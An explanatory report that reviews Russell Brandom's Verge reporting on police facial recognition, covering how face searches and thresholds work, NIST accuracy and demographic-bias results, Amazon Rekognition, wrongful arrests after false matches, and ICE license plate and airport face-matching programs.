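# Russell Brandom's reporting on police facial recognition at The Verge

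## Who is Russell Brandom, and how does police facial recognition work?

Russell Brandom is a technology journalist who wrote about facial recognition and other surveillance software for The Verge, an American technology news site. Facial recognition software compares faces in images and scores how similar they are. Police mostly use it to identify unknown people. An officer might take an image from a shop camera and search for matches in a large collection of named photos, such as mugshots.

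Brandom has covered the technology industry since 2012, according to his staff biography at TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups. He graduated from Yale, worked as a staff writer at UrbanDaddy and then spent about ten years at The Verge, as a senior reporter and, from September 2018, as policy editor. *Policy editor Brandom departs The Verge* (Roush, 2022) reported his exit that December. He then joined Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, where he led coverage of how American firms such as Apple, Amazon and Meta operate abroad, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. He left in October 2024, and TechCrunch later hired him as its artificial intelligence editor.

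Brandom's byline is on at least five articles about facial recognition, surveillance databases and automated scoring. Four date from January to June 2018, when he was still a reporter, and one from December 2020. He may also have shaped much of The Verge's coverage after September 2018 without being named, because bylines credit writers and not editors. Two earlier Verge articles, from July 2014 and May 2017, help explain the technology, but they circulate in copies without a byline, so this report credits them to The Verge.

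### How a search runs

Facial recognition is used for verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one check of whether two images show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveler with their passport photo. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares an unknown face with many stored faces, as when police search for a suspect's name.

The search starts when the software finds the face in the photo and turns it into a template, a string of numbers that encodes its features. Developers encode faces differently. In *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) found that templates ranged from 128 bytes to about 109,000 across the 36 algorithms that NIST, the US standards institute, tested on video. The software has already made a template for every photo in the gallery, the set of stored, named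 faces. It scores the new template's similarity to each of these and sorts the names from the highest score down.

The operator can then either set a threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match, or ask for the top 20 or 50 names regardless of score. Either way, the software produces a list of candidates, and an officer or trained examiner reviews the photos to decide whether any of them shows the person in the picture.

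Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) give a worked example with made-up names in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. A video clip of a woman, Marcia, produces a list with Marcia on top at 4.498 and Mei second at 1.616. With a threshold of 4.0, the software correctly reports one match. If the software loses track of her and picks her up again, it runs a separate search for each stretch of video. One of those searches puts Mary on top at 3.142 and Marcia third at 1.626. The threshold would suppress that whole list, but an officer working without one would see Mary's face first.

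A search returns a top name even when the person in the photo isn't in the gallery, as is common in police work. Grother and colleagues link the share of criminal-database searches that have a correct answer to the US reoffending rate, which they put at around 0.6. If that rough figure is right, about four in ten searches have no correct answer.

### Thresholds

The software can make a false match, which is a reported match between two different people, or a miss, which is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, because it also rejects some true pairs that scored low for reasons such as a bad angle, poor light or an old photo. Lowering it does the reverse. No setting minimizes both errors, and reducing both at once requires better software or better pictures.

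NIST's video test has a clean demonstration. Its staff took 248 short clips of people walking up to a boarding-pass reader with a webcam beside it, and searched each clip against galleries of 480, 4,800 and 48,000 portrait photos. They then set the threshold so that the software made exactly 1, 10 or 100 false matches over all the clips. They also counted misses with no threshold at all, looking only at whether the right name came first or came in the top 20. These are the miss rates for one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC:

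| Faces in gallery | 1 false match allowed | 10 allowed | 100 allowed | No threshold, top name only | No threshold, top 20 names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 6.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 4,800 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 48,000 | 25.0% | 9.7% | 6.9% | 4.4% | 0.8% |

The same software on the same clips misses either a quarter of the people or fewer than one in a hundred, depending on the setting and the gallery. NIST therefore writes the miss rate as FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), a function of the number of people in the gallery (*N*), the number of candidates the examiner looks at (*R*) and the threshold (*T*). Grother and colleagues call stating performance as a single number "incomplete and very often misleading."

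The right threshold depends on the use. Live facial recognition checks the faces in a camera feed against a watchlist, and nearly everyone who passes a camera in a railway station isn't on it. With thousands of faces an hour, staff would be swamped with false alarms unless the threshold were high. A detective with one picture of a bank robber can lower the threshold and go through the list of possible matches by hand. This finds many weak but correct matches, as the right-hand columns show, but the detective's judgment is then the only check against investigating a stranger by mistake.

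### Gallery size

Each stored face is one more chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches in a search is roughly the gallery size multiplied by the false match rate per comparison:

expected false matches ≈ *N* × *f*

If software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a hypothetical rate, a search of 10 million faces would return about ten wrong people. A search of the 480 faces on a full airliner would produce a false match about once in 2,000 searches. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes the same rate for everyone, and real rates vary with family resemblance, photo quality, race and sex.

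An agency with a big gallery can raise the threshold to bring false matches back down, but the system will then miss more correct matches. This is why the miss rate rises down the columns of the table. It rises slowly, though. For most algorithms in the NIST test, each tenfold increase in gallery size added a similar amount to the miss rate. Grother and colleagues regard this slow growth as the basic reason facial recognition is useful at all with large populations.

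In May 2017, The Verge published *Airport face recognition could extend to US citizens, says Customs*, an article on a plan to check departing passengers by face. It reported that even the best algorithms missed a quarter of suspects at a boarding gate when the gallery held 48,000 faces, but only 1 percent when it held 480. The customs agency was keeping the gallery small by comparing each passenger only with others on the flight.

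Smaller galleries do reduce misses, but the contrast is overstated because the two figures appear to come from different settings. Two of NEC's three algorithms missed a quarter of people when NIST allowed one false match, while the 1 percent rate is for searches with no threshold. With one false match allowed, the best algorithm missed 6 percent of people at 480 faces and 18 percent at 48,000. With no threshold, it missed 1 percent and 4 percent. The smaller gallery therefore cut misses to about a third or a quarter, not to the twenty-fifth that the two figures imply.

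### The FBI against Facebook

The Verge had covered a harder version of this problem in July 2014, in *Why Facebook is beating the FBI at facial recognition*. The FBI was about to fully launch its national photo database, Next Generation Identification. Citing work by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, The Verge reported that the system returned a ranked list of 50 names and guaranteed only an 85 percent chance that the suspect's name was among them. Facebook's DeepFace could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether two pictures showed the same person. The Verge concluded that Facebook was outperforming the FBI, and that facial recognition was good for tagging photos but "almost useless if you're trying to ID a suspect."

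The two percentages measure performance on different tasks. DeepFace scored 97.25 percent, against 97.53 percent for people, as the privacy association IAPP noted at the time. The score came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of some 13,000 web photos that researchers use to test verification, according to Fortune (2015). A coin toss would correctly judge whether two photos show the same person about half the time. The FBI's 85 percent is for identification. In NIST's notation, the guarantee is that FNIR(*N*, 50, 0) is no more than 0.15, with *N* in the millions. The FBI held about 50 million photos, so if each showed a different person, fifty names drawn at random would include the right one about once in a million tries. Compared with chance, 85 percent is the more impressive number.

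If DeepFace wrongly matched 3 percent of stranger pairs, a rate chosen only for illustration, an FBI search of 50 million photos would return 1.5 million wrong people. Facebook could have raised the match threshold to shorten the list, but DeepFace would then have missed more true matches, and the 97 percent figure doesn't show how many more.

The Verge acknowledged that it "isn't an exact comparison," because Facebook knows who a user's friends are and compares each face with fewer possibilities. That fairly describes photo tagging, but the 97 percent score didn't come from tagging, and DeepFace was still a research project, so the caveat explains only part of the mismatch.

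Calling the technology "almost useless" was too strong even in 2014, because a system that puts six out of seven suspects on a list of 50 gives a detective leads, as long as nobody treats the list as proof. The Verge was judging face matches by the standard of fingerprints, which can stand up in court. Its doubts about surveillance cameras were better founded. Shahar Belkin, chief technology officer of FST Biometrics, told The Verge that the software needs a face within about 15 degrees of straight-on, which ceiling cameras rarely get. Grother and colleagues later gave the same figure as a conservative limit. Belkin also predicted that false matches would "kill these systems" and expected no solution for five to ten years.

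### How accurate is it now?

Those ten years have passed, and the software has improved enormously on good photos. NIST's one-to-many tests search millions of portraits, and by 2019 the best algorithms missed about 0.1 percent of people in galleries of 12 million, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. In February 2023 the French company Idemia got 99.88 percent right in the 12-million mugshot category, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NEC's miss rate in the July 2024 round was 0.15 percent with the false match rate held fixed, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), so the low miss rates don't depend on letting false matches through. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in every mugshot category, with galleries of up to 12 million,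 and over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photos than its own 2025 entry. These miss rates are far lower than that of the FBI's system, which could miss 15 percent of suspects with 50 guesses.

Mugshots are easier to match than the poor-quality images police often have of suspects, but software has also improved greatly on those. Hom and colleagues reran NIST's old videos with software from 2024. The footage most like that from a bank or shop is a set of low-resolution webcam clips, shot from above, of people collecting luggage. In searches against 4,800 faces, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 45 percent of the people in these clips, while the miss rate for the best of 2024 rounded to zero. At the boarding gate, with 48,000 faces, misses fell from 9 percent to zero. (The slides list the 9 percent under a setting of one false match, but it matches the 2017 results for ten.) In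 an airport-style concourse, misses fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. Television footage of public figures, whose heads are turned in many directions, remains hard, with 20 percent missed.

The 2014 verdict no longer holds. The Verge had expected the FBI to catch up, but thought the agency would need Facebook's data, perhaps through a court order. Instead, researchers trained neural networks on labeled photos they downloaded from social media, and commercial developers adopted the method.

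A police search may still be less accurate than 99.9 percent. In its 2019 test, NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, the scores were too weak to separate a true match from a false one, so a person had to decide. Many of the video trials used portraits taken the same day as the footage, while a mugshot may be years old. Accuracy also varies widely between products, and a department doesn't necessarily have the best one. On the easy boarding-gate clips, with only 480 faces to search, the 2015 algorithms failed to put the right name first between 1 percent and 95 percent of the time, depending on the algorithm.

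NIST also scores the software alone, before an officer makes a decision. Grother and colleagues warn that people make recognition errors too, so an agency has to work out the combined error rate of software and reviewer. Better software can make the reviewer's job harder when the suspect isn't in the gallery, because it fills the top of the list with the strangers who look most like him.

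## What did he report about Amazon Rekognition, and were the warnings about bias borne out?

Brandom wrote two articles in May 2018 about Rekognition, an image-analysis service that Amazon had launched in 2016 as part of its cloud business. The first, a news report on its sale to police, made the police projects sound more advanced than they were. The second, a column published the next day, has held up better. In it, he warned that Amazon had released nothing on whether the software made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Error rates do differ by race and sex, and police have since arrested innocent people, most of them Black, after false matches. But careless investigation contributed at least as much to those arrests as the software did.

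### The records and the first reports

The story came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, after a six-month investigation. On 22 May it released emails between Amazon and two customers, the city of Orlando in Florida and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. In *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, the group said that Washington County's deputies had an app to compare any image with 300,000 faces, and that agencies in California and Arizona were interested too. The group and 35 other organizations asked Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop providing facial recognition to governments.

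*Amazon is selling police departments a real-time facial recognition system* (Brandom, 2018) covered the release that morning. Brandom described a "powerful real-time facial recognition system" that could draw on body cameras and city surveillance cameras, and noted that nondisclosure agreements had helped keep it out of public view. His account of Orlando relied on a talk in Seoul by Ranju Das, Rekognition's project director. Das said that "there are cameras all over the city" and that Amazon was searching their footage in real time for faces the city had chosen. Citing the Washington Post, Brandom added that Washington County paid $6 to $12 a month and could scan mugshots against real-time footage.

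A little over an hour later, Brandom added Amazon's reply. The company said that it suspends customers who break the law or use its services irresponsibly, and that outlawing new technology because some people might abuse it would make life worse. In the reply as he quoted it, Amazon didn't dispute what Das had said.

Officials soon disputed or qualified both claims about live searches. Washington County said it didn't use Rekognition in real time and didn't intend to, according to NPR's *Orlando Police testing Amazon's real-time facial recognition*. Its deputies uploaded photos of suspects and got results back. Orlando's police first said that they weren't using the software in any public space. Police chief John Mina revised this account at a press conference on 24 May, which The Verge covered in *Orlando Police scramble to defend Amazon facial recognition pilot*. He said that three cameras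 did face public areas downtown, but that the police had uploaded only the faces of seven volunteer officers to search for. Amazon had meanwhile stated, in a notice added to the video of Das's talk, that he misspoke and that Orlando hadn't installed cameras all over the city.

Brandom's first report claimed too much about both customers. The error about Orlando was understandable, because his source was the head of the project describing his own product, and the police chief's first account was also wrong. The live system did exist on a small scale. It processed more faces than those of Mina's seven volunteers, because the software had to analyze other people walking past to pick out the seven officers on a street.

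### The end of the Orlando pilot

More details emerged in records published in October 2018. According to BuzzFeed News' *With No Laws To Guide It*, an Amazon team spent two days in February 2018 connecting eight cameras to Rekognition. An Amazon employee then emailed the police that the system had produced "positive hits, and some missed faces." Amazon covered $39,000 of the cost and gave officers documentation but no hands-on training. The city let the pilot lapse in June, after about a month of public criticism, and started a second one on 18 October.

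The second pilot ended in July 2019. Brandom's colleague Nick Statt reported in *Orlando police once again ditch Amazon's facial recognition software* that the city lacked the equipment and bandwidth, and that Amazon's staff hadn't got even one reliable live stream running. The city's chief information officer said that nobody had ever tested the system on a live image. This can only be true of the second pilot, given the hits and misses in the February 2018 email. Washington County went on using Rekognition with still photos.

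### The column of 23 May

In his column *Amazon needs to come clean about racial bias in its algorithms*, Brandom wrote that facial recognition had long made more errors with women and people of color, and that the most concrete danger in police work was the false match, which can get an innocent person stopped or arrested. NIST was already running a public test of 60 algorithms and reporting their error rates by race and sex. Amazon's algorithm wasn't among them, and the company gave Brandom no bias data of its own when he asked. The NIST test was voluntary, so Amazon had no reason to join unless someone required it to. Brandom concluded that companies should publish bias results before anyone uses such systems in public, whether through voluntary testing, state transparency laws or some other rule.

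Brandom was right to concentrate on false matches. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. Miss rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, but false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the highest-quality photos, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches and Eastern Europeans the fewest, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In US mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people.

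### Is the problem solvable?

Brandom called bias "an industry-wide problem" but a solvable one. He cited a NIST chart on which the best algorithms from NEC and Tongyi Trans showed hardly any gap between groups. He presumed that the companies had kept working on their training photos until the gap closed.

The chart couldn't support a conclusion that strong. It plotted false matches on one axis and misses on the other, and Brandom told readers that "higher is worse." But most systems apply one threshold to everyone, and at that threshold two groups with identical lines on the chart can still have different error rates, with one group getting many more false matches and the other more misses. Grother and colleagues later criticized academic studies for comparing groups at equal false match rates, which hides gaps in false matches. The chart also covered only verification. NIST published its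 first results by race for identification, which is what police mostly do, in December 2019.

Those results partly supported him. NIST could detect no difference in false matches between groups for some identification algorithms, including ones from NEC and Idemia. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, took this as a rebuttal of the whole complaint about bias. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) argued that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences in error rates.

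More recent verification results look worse. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reviewed them in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. With the top algorithm as of March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, West Africans had about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans. Some of this gap may come from mislabeled photos or small samples, and the chief scientist of a leading vendor told FAS that he sees a racial gap of about 1.5 times in practice. Some developers have narrowed the gap since 2018, while for others it has grown.

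Error rates can be low for every group and still differ between groups by a large ratio, which is partly why both camps can cite NIST. The ratio matters more in a big search. Suppose a gallery holds a million people from each of two groups, and strangers match falsely once in a million comparisons within the first group and 23 times in a million within the second. A search for someone in the first group would return about one wrong person, and a search for someone in the second about 23. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that its verification results apply to search software that compares faces pair by pair, but that other designs need their own tests.

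"Reducible" would have been a safer word than "solvable." Better training data probably helps, as the results from Chinese developers suggest, but it's harder to get right than Brandom implied. FAS describes a collection built to have equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces appeared larger in the pictures. Better cameras don't close the gap in false matches, because false matches come mainly from real resemblance between faces and happen even in pristine photos.

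It is also unclear how far these scores apply to police photos. Grother and colleagues used no images from surveillance video. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, point out that even the less controlled photos in NIST's main test come from service-desk webcams, which don't capture rain, crowds or half-hidden faces. NIST's video tests show that software has become much better at finding the right person in poor footage, but this is weak evidence about false matches by race. According to FAS, nobody has a large collection of such footage with the demographic labels needed to measure them, and some evidence suggests that the gaps widen as the task gets harder. A department that followed Brandom's advice and checked NIST's tables would know which products to avoid, but not how often its own searches go wrong. The Policing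 Project, based at New York University's law school, therefore recommends testing each agency's system as officers use it.

### The ACLU's test of Congress

Amazon still hadn't published any bias results when the ACLU ran its own test that July. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the group loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them with photos of all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent. The test, which cost $12.33, produced 28 false matches, including one for the civil rights leader John Lewis.

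Each search compared one member with 25,000 faces, which makes about 13.4 million comparisons in all:

535 × 25,000 = 13,375,000

13,375,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 478,000

One false match in 478,000 comparisons sounds negligible, but it was enough to flag 5 percent of the people searched.

Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched about 11 of the 107 members of color (10 percent) and 17 of the other 428 (4 percent). If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. But the result is weak evidence about the algorithm itself because, as Amazon pointed out, a gallery with a disproportionate number of people of color would produce more false matches for members of color.

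Amazon objected mainly to the threshold the ACLU used. It said on 26 July that police should use at least 95 percent, and a day later it said 99, according to *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Amazon's Matt Wood then searched for the members of Congress among 850,000 faces at 99 percent and got no false matches, according to the CCTV User Group. This is good evidence that the threshold caused the ACLU's result. But a count of false matches doesn't show how many correct matches the higher threshold would reject. Amazon also hadn't always given police this advice. In June 2017, it and Washington County published instructions for searching arrest photos that used a threshold of 85 percent.

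Washington County used no minimum score for matches. Chris Adzima, the analyst who ran its system, said that it returned the five most likely faces and an investigator then looked for possible leads among them (Suppe, 2018, *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*). Deputies never saw the scores, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Futurism's *Radical Misuse*. In early 2019, Menegus's Gizmodo article *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined by its only known police client* described a slide from the sheriff's office in which a correct match scored 96.03 percent. Deputies would have lost that lead under the 99 percent threshold Amazon recommended.

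Amazon told Gizmodo that ignoring its 99 percent advice wasn't irresponsible. An Amazon manager defended the county's practice on Twitter, and the company then went back to recommending 99 percent, as the Project On Government Oversight recorded in *About-Face*.

The ACLU's test returned fewer wrong names than the county's settings would have. Rekognition returned no name for 95 percent of the members of Congress. On the county's settings, it would have returned five strangers for each member, 2,675 candidates in all, and a reviewer would have had to reject every one. Grother and colleagues note that differences in the software's false match rate no longer matter when every search returns the same number of candidates. The outcome then depends on the reviewer, and studies have found that people vary widely at comparing faces and that many are poor at it.

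### The arrests

Brandom warned that facial recognition would add to the risk of "wrongful accusation and arrest for non-white people." Nine months later, in February 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, a 2026 article by Yu and Wessler for the ACLU, lists 14 cases, of which Parks's is the earliest.

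Other counts differ, mainly because each covers only the cases known when it was made. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). That August, Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* put the number at ten, while FAS still gave "at least nine" in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called Robert Dillon the fifteenth, but he is already among the ACLU's 14. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case is described below, isn't on the ACLU's list, and adding him brings the total to at least 15.

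The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to surface and police often don't have to disclose that they used the software. There's also no good way to calculate an error rate from the count. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in their first five years of using it, and nobody has published how many were mistakes.

Nine of the ten people in the August 2025 count were Black, which fits Brandom's warning. This doesn't prove that biased algorithms were the cause, since police may search for Black suspects more often or use galleries with more Black faces. The ACLU's list doesn't identify the software used in each case, so it can't show whether Amazon's was involved. Several of the more recently publicized cases involve white people.

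One of them is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. In late 2019 and early 2020, a woman impersonated customers at Maryland bank branches and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the thief's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's case.

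Detectives compared the photos by eye and thought the women looked alike. They didn't check whether Williams had been in Maryland, though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and they didn't follow up on a name on a fraudulent check. Military police at a base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021, when she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

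Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after running a facial recognition search on a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. FAS says nobody could expect a reliable identification from such an image, and the police had no corroborating evidence. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail.

In all of these cases the software proposed the wrong person. A more accurate algorithm might have ranked the real culprit first, but only if that person was in the gallery. Police often then made worse mistakes. In at least seven cases, according to Yu and Wessler, they put the software's candidate into a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the candidate. The witness was responding to the same resemblance as the software, so the choice wasn't independent confirmation. Officers also overlooked plain contradictions. Porcha Woodruff was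 eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller than the man police wanted.

Publishing bias results, as Brandom proposed, would have helped departments choose better software, but it wouldn't have made a detective check an alibi. Many departments already had rules against arresting people on a match alone, including the police in Florence, Kentucky, who arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, and he sued the detective. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated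 conclusion by AI," and that the detective wasn't immune from the suit at this stage.

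## Which other databases and scoring systems did he cover, and who could check them?

Brandom also reported on a Maryland photo database, a national network of license plate cameras, and the face matching of travelers at US airports. People outside the agencies had little way to check how well these systems worked or how officials used them. Most of what outsiders learned came from lawsuits, records requests, and leaks. The same was true of predictive policing and of the face search company Clearview AI, although none of the articles confirmed as his covers either.

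| System | What went in | What came out | Who used it | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland's photo database | Driver's license photos and mugshots | Possible names for a face | Maryland police | Rare audits |
| Vigilant's license plate network | Plate photos from private firms and police | A car's past locations and alerts on new ones | Immigration agents and police | Search logs, released after a lawsuit |
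| Customs risk score | Age, gender, country of origin and other data | Travelers to pull aside | Border officers | None open to travelers |
| PredPol | Past crime reports | Places where crime was likely | Police departments | An analysis by journalists |
| Clearview AI | Photos copied from websites | Other photos of the same person, with links | Police and, at first, private firms | Lawsuits, regulators and leaked data |

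### The Capital Gazette search

On 28 June 2018, a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette, a newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland. The man police arrested carried no identification and wouldn't cooperate, and their first attempt to fingerprint him failed. The next day, in The Verge's *How facial recognition helped police identify the Capital Gazette shooter*, Brandom explained how they identified him as Jarrod Ramos.

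Police photographed Ramos, the suspect, and sent the picture to a state analysis center, according to MIT Technology Review's *Capital Gazette shooting suspect was identified using face recognition technology*. The center searched a gallery of over 10 million photos, which included the state's entire driver's license database and pictures of known offenders. It could also search 25 million FBI mugshots. Ramos had a harassment conviction, so Brandom thought it likely that his mugshot was in at least one of the two collections. The county's police chief, Timothy Altomare, called the result "a huge win for us."

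The conditions were close to ideal. The suspect was already in custody, so police didn't have to rely on a blurry frame from a shop camera, and he was very probably in the gallery. A wrong name would have delayed the police, whereas in the wrongful arrests described earlier it led them to a stranger. The case is good evidence that facial recognition can identify an uncooperative prisoner, but it provides little evidence of how often searches from surveillance footage find the right person.

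Brandom's main reservation was about the gallery, from which police were supposed to remove people who were arrested but turned out to be innocent. He wrote that audits were too rare to show whether they did. The Independent's *How Maryland police used facial recognition to catch Annapolis shooter Jarrod Ramos* quoted his warning. It also quoted the activist and data scientist Samuel Sinyangwe, who said there were few checks on how police used such systems.

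### How a mugshot gallery carries over disparities in arrests

Brandom also pointed to racial disparities in arrest rates and said the software's higher error rates for Black people would compound them. The disparities would matter even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because a search can only return people whose photos are in the database being searched.

Suppose a city has two groups of 100,000 people each, and police have arrested 5 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. The mugshot gallery holds 5,000 faces from A and 15,000 from B. If every stored face has the same chance of falsely matching a stranger's photo, three-quarters of the false matches will be people from B. A randomly chosen resident of B is three times as likely to be falsely matched as a resident of A.

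In practice, people who look alike often belong to the same group, so it also matters whom the police are searching for. If false matches happened only within groups, the expected number for each group would be:

expected false matches = searches for members of the group × the group's faces in the gallery × *f*

*f* is the false match rate per comparison, as before. If police also ran three times as many searches for suspects from B, B would have nine times as many false matches as A. Heavier policing of a neighborhood can easily raise both numbers.

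Correct matches are uneven too, because an offender with an old mugshot is easier to find than one without. The police will therefore solve more of the crimes committed by people from B, and each of those arrests may add another photo to the gallery.

Adding driver's license photos, as Maryland did, makes the gallery more representative because most adults have a license. But it also exposes millions of people who have never been arrested to police searches. Deleting the mugshots of people who were cleared would reduce the disparity without exposing more people to searches, but only an audit can show whether those mugshots are deleted.

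### ICE and license plates

In January 2018, Brandom broke the news that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had gained access to a national database of license plate sightings. *ICE is about to start tracking license plates across the US* (Brandom, 2018) reported that an ICE representative had named Vigilant Solutions as the source of the data. Vigilant had more than 2 billion license plate photos, most of them collected from car repossession agencies, other private groups and police cars with cameras. Its network added up to 100 million sightings a month, each with a date, time and GPS coordinates.

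An ICE agent could enter a license plate and see everywhere the network had recorded the car in the past five years. Those locations could reveal where the driver lived, or who their associates were if the car was often in the same parking lot. The agent could also put the plate on a "hot list" and get an email whenever a camera recorded it again. Agents could upload up to 2,500 plates at a time, but the government's privacy assessment didn't specify how often, so the upload limit didn't cap the total.

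A license plate search can do harm even when it is perfectly accurate, because it reveals a record of someone's movements. The risk depends on who can search, for what reasons, and who reviews the searches.

The contract had limits. Plates dropped off the hot list after a year, ICE said it wouldn't add data of its own, and the system logged searches so that supervisors could trace abuse. But these were all internal checks, and ICE's record with those was poor. In 2014, privacy concerns led Homeland Security secretary Jeh Johnson to cancel an earlier plan to buy plate data, but two field offices signed contracts with Vigilant anyway.

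Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told Brandom that Congress probably wouldn't have approved such a database if ICE had proposed building one. ICE avoided having to ask by buying access from a private company. It made the purchase through an intermediary, the publisher West, according to HSToday's *ICE Acquires License Plate Tracking Data Through Sole Source Contract*.

The public saw the search logs only because the ACLU of Northern California sued for them in May 2018. The ACLU's *Records Reveal ICE Using Mass Surveillance Database to Track People* reported that more than 9,000 ICE agents had access to the database under a $6.1 million contract. Talla and Cagle (2019), in *Records Reveal ICE Agents Run Thousands of License Plate Queries a Month*, found thousands of searches in each of seven months of 2018. For one search that February, the agent typed the reason "ADMINISTRATIVE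 SPOUSE OF TARGET." Agents were searching for relatives of the people they wanted, much as Brandom had expected. The logs show the reason an agent gave, but somebody still has to check whether it was true or good enough.

ICE's tools have since become much more powerful. Under the second Trump administration, the agency invited staff to demonstrations of an app called Mobile Companion, which 404 Media's *This App Lets ICE Track Vehicles and Owners Across the Country* described from internal material. An officer can scan a plate in the street and see where else cameras have recorded the car. The app can also combine this with driver's license, credit, marriage, vehicle ownership and voter records, predict where the car may go next, and collect face scans. Motorola Solutions, which bought Vigilant in 2019, supplies the technology together with Thomson Reuters, West's parent company.

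Each scan also adds a record to the database, so ICE has apparently abandoned its 2018 promise not to contribute data. License plates are now one source among many. A leaked document that 404 Media published in 2026 listed smartphone location data, facial recognition apps and tools for approaching people undercover online, according to Cushing and Masnick's *clearview* page at Techdirt.

### Airport face matching and the secret risk score

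The Verge's May 2017 article on airport facial recognition also described an older system, a secret algorithm that US Customs and Border Protection used to assess how risky each traveler was, based on age, gender, country of origin and other data. Officers could pull flagged travelers aside, question them or refuse them entry. The FBI requested some stops because it wanted to recruit informants from particular regions or communities. Officers had also used the screening to press visa holders for access to their Facebook and Twitter accounts.

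Face matching establishes who a traveler is, while the risk score influences what happens to them next. A traveler who is misidentified will usually notice and can show a passport, but one with a wrong score may notice only that officers keep stopping them. Jeremie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was suing for details of the algorithm, told The Verge that such people would have "no idea why and no real recourse."

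Facial recognition could make the score matter more by letting officers act on it sooner. John Wagner, a senior Customs official, wanted to sort arriving passengers into lanes, with one for everyone due for extra questioning and another for people with short connections. A more accurate camera would not correct a bad score, so a passenger it identified correctly could still be sent to the wrong lane.

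At the time, the program was checking passengers on a single route, from Atlanta to Tokyo, with seven more airports due that summer. Brandom covered it again on 18 December 2020 in The Verge article *US plans major expansion of facial recognition authority at airports*, reporting that Customs had proposed a rule that would let it photograph any noncitizen entering or leaving the country and expand the program at its own discretion. US citizens could opt out.

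Brandom also noticed that the program's purpose had grown from verifying identities and catching visa fraud to include comparing travelers' photos with those of people on terrorism watchlists and people with outstanding warrants. The public had until 21 December to comment. The watchdog group POGO (2020) urged Customs to halt the program instead of expanding it, citing the risks of misidentification, unequal effects and further growth in its purpose.

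The expansion went ahead, and by 2024 Customs was matching faces at more than 200 airports, 13 seaports and nearly 100 land crossings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face Scans Embraced by Agencies Despite Nagging Mistrust*. The agency deleted citizens' photos after 12 hours but kept foreigners' photos for decades. The Department of Homeland Security finalized the rule in October 2025, and it took effect that December.

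### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. No confirmed article on the subject carries Brandom's byline. Another Verge reporter, Stroud, covered it in *Official Police Business*, a weekly column on police technology. In May 2016, Stroud asked whether the forecasts worked and noted that good data was hard to find. Chicago already had a "heat list" of the residents supposedly most likely to be involved in a shooting.

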